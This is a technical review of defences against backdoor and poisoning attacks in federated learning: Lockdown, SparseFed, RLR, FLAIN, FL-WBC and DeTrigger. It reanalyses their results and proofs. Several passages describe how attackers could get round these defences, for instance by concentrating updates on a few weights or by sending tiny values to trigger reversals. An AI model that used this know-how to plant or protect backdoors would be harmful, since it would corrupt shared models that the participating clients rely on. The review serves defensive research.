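The published figures for uneven data in the test against scaled-up updates may be wrong. They are identical to the figures for even data on all three measures: 89.9% accuracy, 3.2% ASR and 86.2% of triggered images classified correctly. That accuracy would also be higher than the 89.0% that FedAvg reached on uneven data with no attackers. Most likely, someone copied the row for even data, in which case there is no published result for this attack on uneven data.

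The other pair of matching rows is for the two adaptive attacks on uneven data. Both list 86.8% accuracy, 86.3% ASR and 13.1% of triggered images classified correctly. At least one of these rows may also be a copying error, but readers can't tell which from the paper. The even-data rows differ from each other and are enough to show that both attacks work.

### Later tests

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, provides the most informative later test of Lockdown. It used 20 clients, 20% of them malicious, twice the share in Lockdown's own main experiment. The table shows the ASR when attackers poisoned half their data with a fixed pattern.

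| Dataset and network | FedAvg, even | Lockdown, even | FedAvg, uneven | Lockdown, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 67.6 | 10.8 | 86.3 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-9 | 99.5 | 24.1 | 99.6 | 40.1 |

The CIFAR-10 results largely confirm the original ones. Without attackers, Lockdown lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on even data and 1.0 on uneven data, less than in its designers' own tests. This is fairly strong confirmation, because the researchers who ran these tests were promoting a rival method and had little reason to make Lockdown look good.

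The CIFAR-100 results do not match the 1.9% and 2.5% that Huang and colleagues reported. When attackers poisoned 30% of their data instead of half, the ASR on even data rose further, to 55.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR was 72.1%, compared with 3.3% in the original paper. The later tests used twice the share of attackers and, at least for CIFAR-100, a different network, so it isn't clear which change matters most. Lockdown's good results on harder datasets may depend on its original set-up.

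Lockdown failed in a test with 100 clients, of which the server sampled 20 per round. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.99% with evenly distributed data and 99.92% with unevenly distributed data. In Lockdown's own algorithm, every client takes part in every round, which is realistic for a few dozen hospitals or banks but not for millions of phones.

Sampling gives each client fewer chances to adjust its mask, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lockdown worked in the original tests when clients could change only 0.4% of their masks. The threshold θ could also be responsible. If 20 of the 100 clients were malicious and the test left θ at 20 or below, the attackers could have saved any weight by themselves.

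The 2.5% and 2.0% reported for Lockdown against a distributed trigger apply only to the full trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed fifteen papers that use this attack, including Lockdown's, and found that none had checked whether a single piece of the trigger still worked after the defence. In their own experiments on undefended models, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR. The pieces may well have failed against Lockdown too, as they did when Lian and colleagues repaired models with a different method, but nobody seems to have tested this.

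## Keeping only the largest changes: SparseFed and its certified radius

Lockdown can fail because clients choose their own masks and the server can't check how they do it. In SparseFed (Panda et al., 2022), the server chooses instead. Each round, it combines all the updates and changes only the k weights with the largest combined update. SparseFed also has a certified radius, a proven limit on how far attackers can move the whole model.

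### The algorithm

L is the largest length an update may have, λ is the server's learning rate, and E is a memory with one entry per weight.

```
E ← 0
in each round:
    send the current weights w to n randomly chosen devices
    each device i trains on its own data and returns an update Δᵢ
    shorten long updates:   Δᵢ ← Δᵢ · min(1, L / ‖Δᵢ‖₂)
    average them:           u ← (1/n) Σᵢ Δᵢ
    add the leftovers:      E ← E + u
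    select:                 s ← the k largest entries of E by absolute value,
                                with zeros elsewhere
    keep the remainder:     E ← E − s
    change the model:       w ← w + λ · s
```

In the printed algorithm, the devices shorten, or clip, their own updates. Attackers would skip that step, so the server has to enforce it. The full version also uses momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier updates to each new one.

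Suppose there are five weights, k is 2 and the first combined update is (0.50, −0.04, 0.30, 0.06, 0.01). The server changes the first and third weights and stores the rest as (0, −0.04, 0, 0.06, 0.01). If the next update is (0.05, 0.03, 0.20, 0.06, 0), the memory becomes (0.05, −0.01, 0.20, 0.12, 0.01). The server now changes the third and fourth weights, and the fourth moves by 0.12, the sum of its updates from both rounds.

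The memory lets through slow, steady attacks as well as slow, steady learning. If the honest updates to a weight cancel out and the attackers push it the same way in every round, the accumulated change will eventually reach the top k. SparseFed only delays such a change, whereas the sign-agreement mask permanently discards each round's push.

Sparsification is better known as a way to save bandwidth, in which clients send only their most important changes. It does not make a system safe by itself, and *Sparsification Under Siege* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against poisoning for such systems. In SparseFed, the server instead selects the coordinates to keep after averaging.

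### Why a minority was expected to lose

Panda and colleagues reasoned that attackers need to change different weights from the honest majority, and that the majority largely decides which weights reach the top k. To get other weights selected, attackers need large values for those weights in their updates, and clipping limits how large these values can be. The defence needs both clipping and sparsification. In a test with 100 malicious devices among 10,000, sparsification without clipping let the attackers change the labels of every image they targeted.

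However, clipping limits an update's length but not how concentrated it is. The CIFAR-10 experiments use L = 5 and a ResNet-9 with 6,568,640 weights. An honest update of length 5, spread evenly over all the weights, has entries of about 0.002. An attacker who puts the same length into 1,000 weights can make each entry 0.158, which is 81 times larger. Real honest updates are uneven, so their largest entries would be well above 0.002. Even so, a rule that selects the largest entries seems to favor an attack that needs only a few weights, as backdoors often do.

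### The theorem

The theorem compares two models trained from the same starting point on the same data, one with attackers and one without. It measures distances in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and makes three assumptions:

- **Attacker's budget.** In each round, attackers can change the combined update by a vector with an L1 norm of at most ρ.
- **Coordinatewise Lipschitz condition.** Write G(w) for the combined update that honest training would produce from weights w. For any two models v and w and every coordinate i, |G(v)ᵢ − G(w)ᵢ| ≤ c · ‖v − w‖₁. A small difference between the models therefore causes only a small difference between their next updates.
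- **Sparsity.** The server changes at most k weights per round, and the vector it applies differs from the combined update by at most γ in the L1 norm. (This γ has nothing to do with flatness.)

Let d be the number of weights and Λ(T) the sum of the learning rates over T rounds. The certified radius is then

R(ρ) = Λ(T) · (1 + c · min(d, 2k))^Λ(T) · (ρ + 2γ)

and the theorem states that the two final models are at most R(ρ) apart. For a server that applies the whole update, the radius is Λ(T) · (1 + cd)^Λ(T) · ρ.

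Sparsity replaces d with 2k inside the power. For the ResNet-9 with k = 1,000, 2k is 3,284 times smaller than d. Sparsity also adds 2γ for the changes that the server holds back.

The theorem allows any distribution of data across devices, and attackers may take part in every round. Their number matters only through ρ.

### How the proof works, and where it fails

The proof follows the distance rₜ between the two models from round to round. The server changes k weights in each model, so at most 2k weights can change differently. On each of these, the honest updates differ by at most c · rₜ₋₁, because the models already differ. The attackers add at most ρ, and the held-back changes add at most γ for each model. Multiplying by the learning rate gives

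rₜ ≤ (1 + 2kcλ) · rₜ₋₁ + λ(ρ + 2γ)

when 2k is below d. Early differences therefore grow in every later round, even if the attackers stop. Panda and colleagues call this propagation error, and it is their main objection to earlier proofs that cover a single round.

This step is sound, but the proof then makes an error in deriving the printed formula. It replaces 1 + 2kcλ with (1 + 2kc)^λ, citing Bernoulli's inequality, which gives a valid upper limit only if the learning rate λ is at least 1. On CIFAR-10 the learning rate never exceeded 0.2.

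A model with one weight gives a counterexample. Let c = 100 and λ = 0.1, and suppose the honest update is always 100 times the weight's current value, which pushes the weight away from zero. Without attackers, a weight that starts at zero stays there. If attackers add ρ to each update, the weight reaches 0.1ρ after one round and 1.2ρ after two. The printed radius is 0.2 · 101^0.2 · ρ, or about 0.5ρ, so the true distance is more than twice the certified limit.

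Panda and colleagues also describe a procedure that avoids the error by computing a radius round by round from the inequality for rₜ. The next calculation uses the same inequality.

### A bound in numbers

The paper gives a value of c only for a single-layer network with inputs between 0 and 1, where c = 1/4. For CIFAR-10, such a network would have 30,720 weights, one for each pair of a pixel value (3,072 in total) and a class (ten in total). The other settings come from the paper's experiments: k = 1,000, L = 5, 2% of devices malicious, and a learning rate of 0.1, which is the average of a schedule that rises from zero to 0.2 and falls back.

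Panda and colleagues set ρ to the malicious share times L, which gives ρ = 0.1 here. But clipping limits the L2 norm, while the theorem uses the L1 norm, which can be up to √d times larger, so the safe value is ρ = 17.5.

SparseFed proves that γ is at most 2L√d · ω/(1 − ω), where ω is the share of the update's L1 norm outside the top k. The paper does not report ω for its experiments. If the top k capture half of the norm, γ is at most 1,753.

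| Rounds | Radius, whole update applied | Radius, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 352 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 18,300 |
| 3 | 1.04 million | 0.93 million |
| 5 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

Sparsity makes the bound worse for the first two rounds and better from the third, but by then the bounds with and without sparsity are both too large to be useful. The CIFAR-10 experiments ran for 2,400 rounds, after which the sparse radius would have more than 4,000 digits.

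The radius also depends very little on the attackers, because ρ makes up only 0.5% of ρ + 2γ in this example. With no attackers, the two models would be identical, but the formula would give almost the same radius.

Panda and colleagues also measured the distance between attacked and unattacked models on CIFAR-10, which was about 31,000 with SparseFed and between 64,000 and 73,000 with three other defences. They treat this as verification of the theory, but almost any measured distance would satisfy a bound this loose. Some of the difference may arise simply because SparseFed leaves most weights unchanged. With k = 1,000, the server makes at most 2.4 million single-weight changes in 2,400 rounds, so at least 63% of the ResNet-9's weights keep their starting values.

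### From distance to predictions

Even a small radius would not limit the ASR without a second proof that connects changes in the weights to changes in the labels. This is easy to prove for the single-layer network. Changing the weights by a total of R changes the gap between two class scores by at most R, so a label can't change if its score leads every other by more than R. After one round of SparseFed in the example, the lead would have to exceed 352. The proof is much harder for a deep network, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

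The measured distances also show that a model can end up further from the unattacked one and still be less affected by the attack. With Bulyan, which combines Krum and the trimmed mean, the CIFAR-10 model ended up 68,000 away and the attack worked on 36.2% of its targets. With the trimmed mean alone, the model ended up 64,000 away, but the attack worked on 44.6%.

Other methods certify the predictions themselves. CRFL, by Xie and colleagues, links changes in the weights to changes in the predictions by taking a vote over noisy copies of the model, which changes only gradually as the weights move. Its certificate depends on the number of attackers, the share of data they poison and the number of training rounds. A second approach, which Cao, Jia and Gong proposed in 2021 and FLCert later developed, trains many models on different groups of clients and lets them vote on each label. Attackers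 can't change the result if enough of the models had no attacker in their group. Fang and Chen point out in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) that certified defences need either a lot of extra training or a strict limit on the trigger's size, and usually reduce accuracy.

Panda and colleagues object that voting doesn't work with very large numbers of devices. The guarantee requires a randomly chosen group to have a more than 50% chance of containing no attackers. If each group contains 1% of the devices, this holds for up to 68 attackers, whether there are 10,000 devices or 100,000. Smaller groups would tolerate more attackers, but each model would then learn from less data. SparseFed's theorem has no such limit on the number of attackers, but its radius is too large to certify anything at this scale either.

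### The original experiments

Panda and colleagues designed SparseFed for large numbers of devices with very uneven data. In their main CIFAR-10 test, each device held five images from a single class. The server sampled 100 devices per round, of which about two were malicious. The attackers took part throughout and sent identical updates. One table lists 100,000 devices, but the appendix gives 10,000, which matches 50,000 training images split five to a device.

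The attackers chose 500 images from the test set, gave each a random wrong label and trained the model to repeat those labels, without using a backdoor trigger. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, 1,000 of 35,000 devices tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1. The table gives the attack's accuracy, the percentage of targeted images that received the attackers' label. Every rule included clipping.

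| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

SparseFed did far better than the other rules on every dataset, but the 4.6% may depend on whether devices scale their updates by the learning rate before clipping. In another CIFAR-10 test with 2% of devices malicious, the attack on SparseFed reached 25.6% when devices scaled their updates, as they do in FedAvg, and only 5.6% when they sent unscaled gradients. Scaling makes honest updates tiny late in training, while attackers still send updates of the full permitted length. Panda and colleagues call the unscaled set-up unrealistic because it requires too much communication. Their remedy is to lower the clipping limit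 along with the learning rate.

The paper's introduction puts the cost in test accuracy at no more than 1%. Its own results on CIFAR-10 without attackers are less favourable:

| Server's rule | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0 | 0 |
| Clipping alone | 88.0 | 2.0 |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 87.0 | 3.0 |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 83.2 | 6.8 |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 79.8 | 10.2 |

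The main text gives k = 1,000 for this network, while the appendix gives 5,000 for most of the experiments. With either value, the loss is between about 7 and 10 points. Panda and colleagues also prove that SparseFed eventually converges as fast as ordinary training, but their formula contains a term that can grow with (d/k)², or about 43 million here, and shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof is therefore compatible with a large loss after 2,400 rounds.

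The SparseFed paper also tests an adaptive attacker who knows in advance which k weights the server will change and puts its whole update there. This attacker does only negligibly better than the ordinary one, but those k weights are mostly the ones with the largest changes from honest clients. The paper does not report an attacker who concentrates its update on a few other weights to force them into the top k, which the clipping example suggests would work better.

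Another test came closer to the case where honest data doesn't contradict the backdoor. In a single round near the end of training, attackers tried to make a next-word model trained on Reddit comments complete a sentence about Athens with an insult. With SparseFed, the backdoor took hold slightly faster than with clipping alone, but later honest training removed it much faster.

### The 2024 re-test

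Wang and colleagues included SparseFed in their comparison of defences against the edge-case attack. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no defence | SparseFed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.9 / 71.7 | 66.2 / 98.4 |
| Twitter | 72.2 / 44.0 | 66.7 / 60.8 |
| Phishing | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 |

SparseFed made the attack more successful on CIFAR-10 and Twitter and did not reduce its success on the phishing task. Wang and colleagues explain that SparseFed keeps only the large entries in the combined update, but malicious updates can produce large entries just as honest updates can.

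The attackers controlled 20% of clients on CIFAR-10, ten times the share in Panda and colleagues' main experiment. In the clipping example, attackers who make up 2% of devices and concentrate on 1,000 weights contribute about 0.003 per weight to the average, compared with 0.002 from honest devices that all agree. At 20%, the attackers contribute 0.032, about 20 times the honest amount. The larger share could account for much of the rise from 4.6% to 98.4%. Panda and colleagues also found that SparseFed's advantage over other defences was greatest when there were few attackers.

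SparseFed did worse than FedAvg against the same attackers, so attacker strength does not explain the difference. Even on Twitter, where attackers controlled only 10% of clients, SparseFed's ASR was 16.8 points higher than FedAvg's. Most likely, the server applied the attackers' few large entries in full and held back many small honest changes that would have counteracted them. Clipping could have added to this if honest updates were longer than malicious ones and lost more of their length.

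The type of attack probably matters too. Panda and colleagues' attackers mostly targeted ordinary images and digits. Honest devices had plenty of similar examples with the right labels, so their updates counteracted the attack. Edge-case inputs are so rare in honest data that honest updates barely counteract attacks that use them. On Reddit, honest training removed the backdoor only after the attackers had stopped, but Wang and colleagues' attackers never stopped.

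Poor settings are another possible cause, because Wang and colleagues don't report the k or the clipping limit they used, and both can make a large difference. Against a simpler attack on CIFAR-10, Panda and colleagues found that clipping alone let through 100% of the attack at a limit of 10, 13.6% at a limit of 5 and 1.4% at a limit of 1, although the strictest limit cut accuracy to 69.1%. Neither paper runs the edge-case attack with 2% of clients malicious and the recommended settings, a test that would show how much of the gap comes from the number of attackers.

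## Reversing or perturbing suspect weights instead of zeroing them

The defences so far either stop a suspect weight from changing or set it to zero. Blocking changes does not remove a backdoor already in the model, and zeroing a weight also erases what honest clients contributed to it. A server could instead push a suspect weight in the opposite direction, or honest clients could add random noise to it.

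### Reversing the step

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, proposed the best-known version of reversal, usually called RLR. Like the sign-agreement mask, it counts the signs of the clients' updates for each weight. Write uₖ for FedAvg's weighted average at weight k and η for the server's learning rate. The server changes the weight by

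+η · uₖ if | Σᵢ sign(Δᵢₖ) | ≥ θ

−η · uₖ otherwise

The threshold θ is a number of votes. With 40 clients and θ = 8, a weight moves normally if at least 24 clients push it in the same direction, which is a sign agreement of 0.2.

Ozdayi and colleagues argue that a backdoored model has different weights from an honest one, so attackers and honest clients must push at least some weights in different directions. If the honest clients disagree about which way to move such a weight, the attackers can decide the direction of the average update. Moving the weight in that direction would then lower the attackers' loss, so moving it in the opposite direction should raise it.

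Reversing could also remove a backdoor that has already formed, which a mask on updates can't do. Ozdayi and colleagues found that the server can train normally, switch to robust learning rate (RLR) near the end of training, and still remove the backdoor. They recommend this partly because RLR slows training when it runs from the start.

Their own results on evenly distributed data were good. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent.

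| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, attacked | RLR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.5 / 1 | 93.4 / 100 | 92.9 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0 / 6.6 | 79.4 / 88.6 | 77.5 / 9.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the coordinate-by-coordinate median and a majority vote on signs both left the attack success rate at 100%. Attackers made up 10% of clients in the CIFAR-10 test, and the trigger was a plus sign.

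RLR has a convergence theorem but no robustness theorem. It assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights (with Lipschitz constant L), that their noise has limited variance σ² and is independent between clients and rounds, and that the weights have an average length below M. The server must also reverse each weight with a probability below 25%. After T rounds with n clients, the average squared length of the gradient is then at most

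2(f(w₀) − f*) / (ηT) + L²M² + Lησ²/n

where f(w₀) is the starting loss and f* the lowest possible loss.

This bound is nearly uninformative because its middle term doesn't shrink with more training. If a minimum of the loss also lies within the limit M, smoothness alone keeps the squared gradient below 4L²M² for every model within the limit, including an untrained one. The 25% condition is also hard to meet. At θ = 8, the server reverses the step in about 73% of rounds if 40 clients' signs on a flat coordinate are as random as coin flips.

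### When reversal does the attacker's work

Wang and colleagues object that RLR reverses the average regardless of who determined it. Suppose an attacker sends −0.1 for a weight on which clients disagree, but the average is still +0.5. A server using FedAvg would raise the weight, and the attack would fail. RLR changes the step to −0.5, which moves the weight in the attacker's direction by five times the amount the attacker sent.

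The three weights from the earlier five-client example show when this matters. The table compares zeroing with reversal at θ = 3, without the trimmed mean.

| Weight | What clients send | Plain average | Zeroing | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four honest clients raise it, attacker sends −1.0 | −0.116 | −0.116 | −0.116 |
| B | Honest entries cancel, attacker sends 0.5 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.100 |
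| C | One honest client sends 0.30, the rest almost nothing | 0.060 | 0 | −0.060 |

Reversal works as intended on weight B, but on weight C it moves the model against the update from the only client with relevant data. Neither reversal nor zeroing is triggered on weight A, so RLR, like zeroing, needs some protection against large values. Ozdayi and colleagues show that RLR also works with a limit on each update's length.

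Limiting the length of updates doesn't stop an attacker from using votes to trigger a reversal. Suppose 36 honest clients split 23 to 13 in favour of raising a weight, a margin of 10, which is enough at θ = 8. If four attackers send tiny negative values, the margin falls to 6 and the server lowers the weight by nearly the full honest average. With zeroing, the same votes would only stop the weight from moving. Ozdayi and colleagues consider an attacker who reverses the sign of its own loss, and argue that this fails because RLR doesn't single out the attacker's update. They do not discuss an attacker who uses tiny values to reverse honest steps.

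The problem gets worse with more attackers. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest a θ between the number of attackers plus one and the number of honest clients. With 4 attackers among 10 clients, θ would be 5 or 6. If all six honest clients push a weight one way and the attackers push it the other way, the margin is 2, which is below θ, so the server reverses the average even though the honest clients determined it. A θ in the suggested range can avoid this only if attackers make up less than a third of the clients.

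### How reversal did in later tests

Wang and colleagues tested RLR against the edge-case attack, alongside a mask that zeroed weights without trimming. This is the closest published comparison of zeroing and reversal.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.9 / 71.7 | 72.2 / 44.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| Zeroing alone | 67.2 / 65.5 | 65.2 / 49.3 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
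| RLR | 65.9 / 45.0 | 63.9 / 44.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 |

Reversal stopped more of the attack than zeroing on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Reversal was no better than FedAvg on Twitter, and neither reversal nor zeroing helped with phishing. Wang and colleagues do not report the θ they used, so some of the difference may come from the threshold. They also didn't combine RLR with the trimmed mean, which had made zeroing far more effective on CIFAR-10.

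Huang and colleagues compared RLR with Lockdown. They used the same θ of 8 and the same numbers of clients and attackers as the original CIFAR-10 experiment, but trained a ResNet-9 to a much higher accuracy. RLR performed badly on uneven data in their tests.

| Data | FedAvg | RLR |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 91.0 / 66.1 | 86.3 / 4.3 |
| β = 0.8 | 89.2 / 74.7 | 82.9 / 24.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 88.8 / 86.4 | 72.9 / 29.5 |
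| β = 0.2 | 84.3 / 74.8 | 64.5 / 82.5 |

On even data, RLR's ASR was slightly lower than Lockdown's 7.1%. At β = 0.5, RLR's ASR was far higher than Lockdown's 3.4%, and its accuracy was 15.9 points below FedAvg's. The ASR of 82.5% at β = 0.2 may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same ASR for β = 0.5 when attackers poison 80% of their data. Even if it is, losing almost 20 points of accuracy at β = 0.2 is a strong reason not to use RLR on such uneven data.

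RLR also did worse with uneven data on CIFAR-100, where its ASR was 1.9% with even data and 36.0% with uneven data. On Tiny-ImageNet, it gave no protection, with an ASR of at least 98% in both cases. When attackers controlled 40% of clients on CIFAR-10, RLR lowered the ASR by at most 10 percentage points, which fits the vote arithmetic above.

### Flipping what training did to quiet neurons

*FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) takes the idea of reversal from RLR but applies it once, after training, and without comparing clients. It looks for neurons that barely activate on ordinary inputs, because these neurons may respond only to a trigger.

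The server works on the first fully connected layer after the network's convolutional layers. It must have saved that layer's starting weights, W₀. After training, it takes these steps:

1. Run a small set of clean, labelled images through the model and record the average signal that each neuron sends into the layer.
2. Mark every neuron whose average signal is at most λ, where λ starts just above the lowest average.
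3. For each marked neuron, replace its weights W₀ + ΔW with W₀ − ΔW, where ΔW is the total change over training.
4. Measure accuracy on the clean images. If it has fallen by less than a tolerance ρ, raise λ slightly and repeat from step 2.
5. Otherwise, scale the layer back to its original overall size and stop.

Suppose a weight started at 0.02 and ended at 0.30. The neuron feeding it outputs 0.001 on average for clean images but 5 when the trigger is present. Through this weight, the trigger adds 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 to the next layer. Zeroing the weight removes this contribution. Reversing the weight's change of 0.28 instead gives 0.02 − 0.28 = −0.26 and a contribution of −1.3, which can counteract backdoor weights that the defence missed. On clean images the contribution is negligible either way.

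Ding and colleagues tested FLAIN with 10 clients, 4 of them malicious. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three target labels. The attackers used a whole trigger when data was evenly distributed across clients and split the trigger among themselves when it was uneven (β = 0.5).

| Defence | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.1 / 97.3 | 79.1 / 94.5 |
| RLR | 78.2 / 85.7 | 69.8 / 87.4 |
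| Deleting quiet neurons' weights | 83.0 / 54.6 | 73.6 / 86.7 |
| FLAIN | 83.7 / 0.1 | 76.0 / 1.8 |

Flipping was much more effective than deletion in the same layer and left accuracy slightly higher. The comparison may not isolate the effect of flipping, because Ding and colleagues describe the search for λ only for FLAIN and do not explain how they set the threshold for deletion. On MNIST and EMNIST, where low-activation neurons are apparently easier to separate, deletion worked about as well as flipping.

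The paper's text reports that FLAIN loses 0.6% accuracy on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, but the listed results show an average loss of 1.4 points. The loss was larger when attackers poisoned less of their data. With 20 clients, 30% of them malicious, accuracy fell by 5.0 points when attackers poisoned 20% of their data and by 0.9 points when they poisoned 60%.

FLAIN's main limitation is that the server needs clean data. The experiments used only 60 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other datasets, but Dao and colleagues argue that a federated server should not have any clean data. Ding and colleagues took their clean data from the validation set, so it matched the clients' data unusually well. They leave a version that needs no clean data to future work.

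They also do not test an attacker who knows about FLAIN. Such an attacker could train the backdoor to use neurons that are active on ordinary images, as the backdoors that survived Wu and colleagues' pruning apparently did. Flipping those neurons would damage the main task.

### Adding noise where an attack would persist

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, studied why an attack's effect can last for many rounds after the attackers stop. They used the answer to design a defence that runs on honest clients and does not change the server's rule.

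Let δ be the difference between the model that training would have produced without the attack and the actual model. In each step of honest training, δ changes approximately as

δ ← (I − ηH) · δ

where I is the identity matrix, η the learning rate and H the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The server then averages the result over the clients.

For a single weight with curvature h, each step multiplies the attacker's change δ by 1 − ηh. If h = 2 and η = 0.01, 13% of the change remains after 100 steps. If h = 0, all of it remains, because the honest gradient is the same with or without it. For a whole model, the change persists if Hδ = 0, which means δ lies in the kernel of H. The directions in this kernel are flat in the honest clients' loss landscape.

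Sun and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST by measuring Hδ after each of ten attacks. It was 3.56 after the first and between 0 and 0.07 after the other nine. They also made the attack stronger by forcing δ towards the kernel.

The full Hessian is far too large to compute, so each client uses the change in a weight's gradient between two consecutive training steps as a rough measure of curvature. At every step after the first, it draws a random value υ for each weight from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. It then applies the rule

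if | gradient now − gradient before | ≤ |υ|, add η · υ to the weight

Suppose υ is 0.3 for two weights, and the gradient of the first changed by 0.02 while the gradient of the second changed by 0.9. The client adds noise only to the first. The mask marks where to add noise, and training continues normally for all weights. The measure is crude because the two steps use different batches of data and a gradient also depends on how other weights moved.

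In the experiments, each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which 5 of the 10 participating devices were malicious. The attackers wanted the model to mislabel either one or ten chosen images, without a trigger. With s = 0.4, confidence in the wrong label for a single image fell below 50% within five rounds, but with the median or the trimmed mean it had not done so after ten rounds.

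FL-WBC lost more accuracy when it recovered faster. Against an attack on a single image, it recovered in one round on even data and within five on uneven data, while losing less than 5% of accuracy. To recover within two rounds on uneven data, it lost up to 15%. Adding noise to every weight did worse, losing up to 30% without recovering within three rounds.

A model that recovers from an attack within a few rounds is still compromised until then. If one round in ten contains an attack and each attack takes five rounds to fade, the model is compromised in about 41% of rounds. Attackers who take part in every round, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, would leave no time for recovery. Sun and colleagues expect the method to extend to backdoors because their analysis of δ doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, but they don't test it against a backdoor.

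### What FL-WBC guarantees

Sun and colleagues call their robustness result a certified guarantee. It is a lower bound on how far δ moves in later rounds from its value in the attack round. The attack's effect therefore can't stay exactly the same, but δ could satisfy the bound by growing or changing direction. The result also doesn't cover the labels the model assigns.

Their convergence theorem makes four assumptions about the clients' losses:

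- **Smoothness.** Gradients change at a limited rate, L.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards in every direction by at least μ, where μ is positive.
- **Limited noise.** The variance of each client's gradient estimates has an upper limit.
- **Limited gradients.** The average squared length of those estimates also has an upper limit.

With a decreasing learning rate, the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The added noise widens the gap by an amount that grows with s².

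The theorem assumes strong convexity, which contradicts the reason for the defence. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the Hessian's kernel contains only zero, so an attack's effect fades under ordinary training and the noise is unnecessary. Attacks on neural networks persist because the loss has flat directions, and the theorem doesn't apply to such losses.

The printed bound also seems to understate the noise. It adds s² to limits on the whole gradient, but independent noise on d weights can have an average squared length of up to d · s². With s = 0.4 and a million weights, the noise term could be as large as 160,000 instead of 0.16.

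Sun and colleagues argue that no attack can adapt to FL-WBC because its noise is random and depends on private data, but they do not test this. An attacker could add similar noise during its own training and keep a backdoor that survives it, without having to predict the defense's exact noise. A successor, LeadFL (2023), also runs on the clients.

### When the suspicion is wrong

If the honest clients' average would raise a weight by 0.06 but the defence wrongly treats the weight as suspect, zeroing the update leaves the weight 0.06 too low. Reversing the update leaves it 0.12 too low, and this error grows each time the server repeats the mistake.

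Huang and colleagues ran RLR without any attackers to measure how much accuracy it loses. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.0% to 86.8% on even data and from 89.0% to 74.4% on uneven data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used a different network and threshold, the sign-agreement mask with trimming lost about 3 points on uneven data. Most of RLR's mistakes on uneven data probably occur on weights like C.

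The server can limit how much accuracy FLAIN sacrifices, but the loss is never zero. The printed procedure has no test for whether a model is already clean, so it keeps flipping weights until accuracy on the clean images has fallen by at least ρ. Ding and colleagues set ρ to no more than 3.5 points, which is 21 additional mistakes on 600 CIFAR-10 images. The limit wouldn't protect a class missing from those images, because its neurons could look inactive and flipping their weights wouldn't lower the measured accuracy.

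FL-WBC makes smaller errors because it keeps the honest step and adds noise with a mean of zero. With η = 0.01, s = 0.4 and 18 noisy steps per round, the noise on one weight has a standard deviation of at most 0.017 for each client, or about 0.005 after averaging over ten clients. However, every honest client adds noise in every round, even when no one has attacked. Sun and colleagues note that clients with only a few classes train only part of the network, so more weights appear flat on their data. The noise also disturbs those weights, some of which may be important to clients who weren't selected for that round.

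## Masks built by looking for the trigger or for what each class needs

After training, FLAIN runs clean images through the model to find neurons with low activation. Two later defences use clean images during training to search more directly for the weights that matter. One reconstructs the trigger and deletes the weights that respond to it. The other identifies the weights each class relies on and shrinks the rest. If such a search succeeds, the server no longer needs honest clients to outvote the attackers on every weight, but it needs its own clean data.

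### Finding a trigger with gradients

Gradients can also measure how a prediction changes with each input pixel. Attackers use these input gradients to craft adversarial examples, and *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses them to look for backdoors.

The method relies on a backdoor trigger working on nearly all images, whereas an adversarial example needs a different alteration for each one. In a backdoored model, the gradient towards the attacker's label should therefore contain a part that varies between images and a part, the trigger, that stays the same. Averaging the gradient over several images weakens the varying part and keeps the trigger.

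For each client's model and each possible target label, the server takes these steps:

1. Run clean images from every class through the model, and compute how a change in each pixel would move the prediction towards the target label.
2. Keep the positive values, average them over the images and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1. The pixels above 0.5 form a candidate trigger.
3. Paste the candidate into the clean images and repeat the calculation to refine it.

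Suppose three images give the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.0), (0.8, 0.6, 0.0, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5) at four pixels. The averages are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 1, 0.14, 0.14 and 0. Only the first pixel is above 0.5, although the third would have been too if only the first image had been used.

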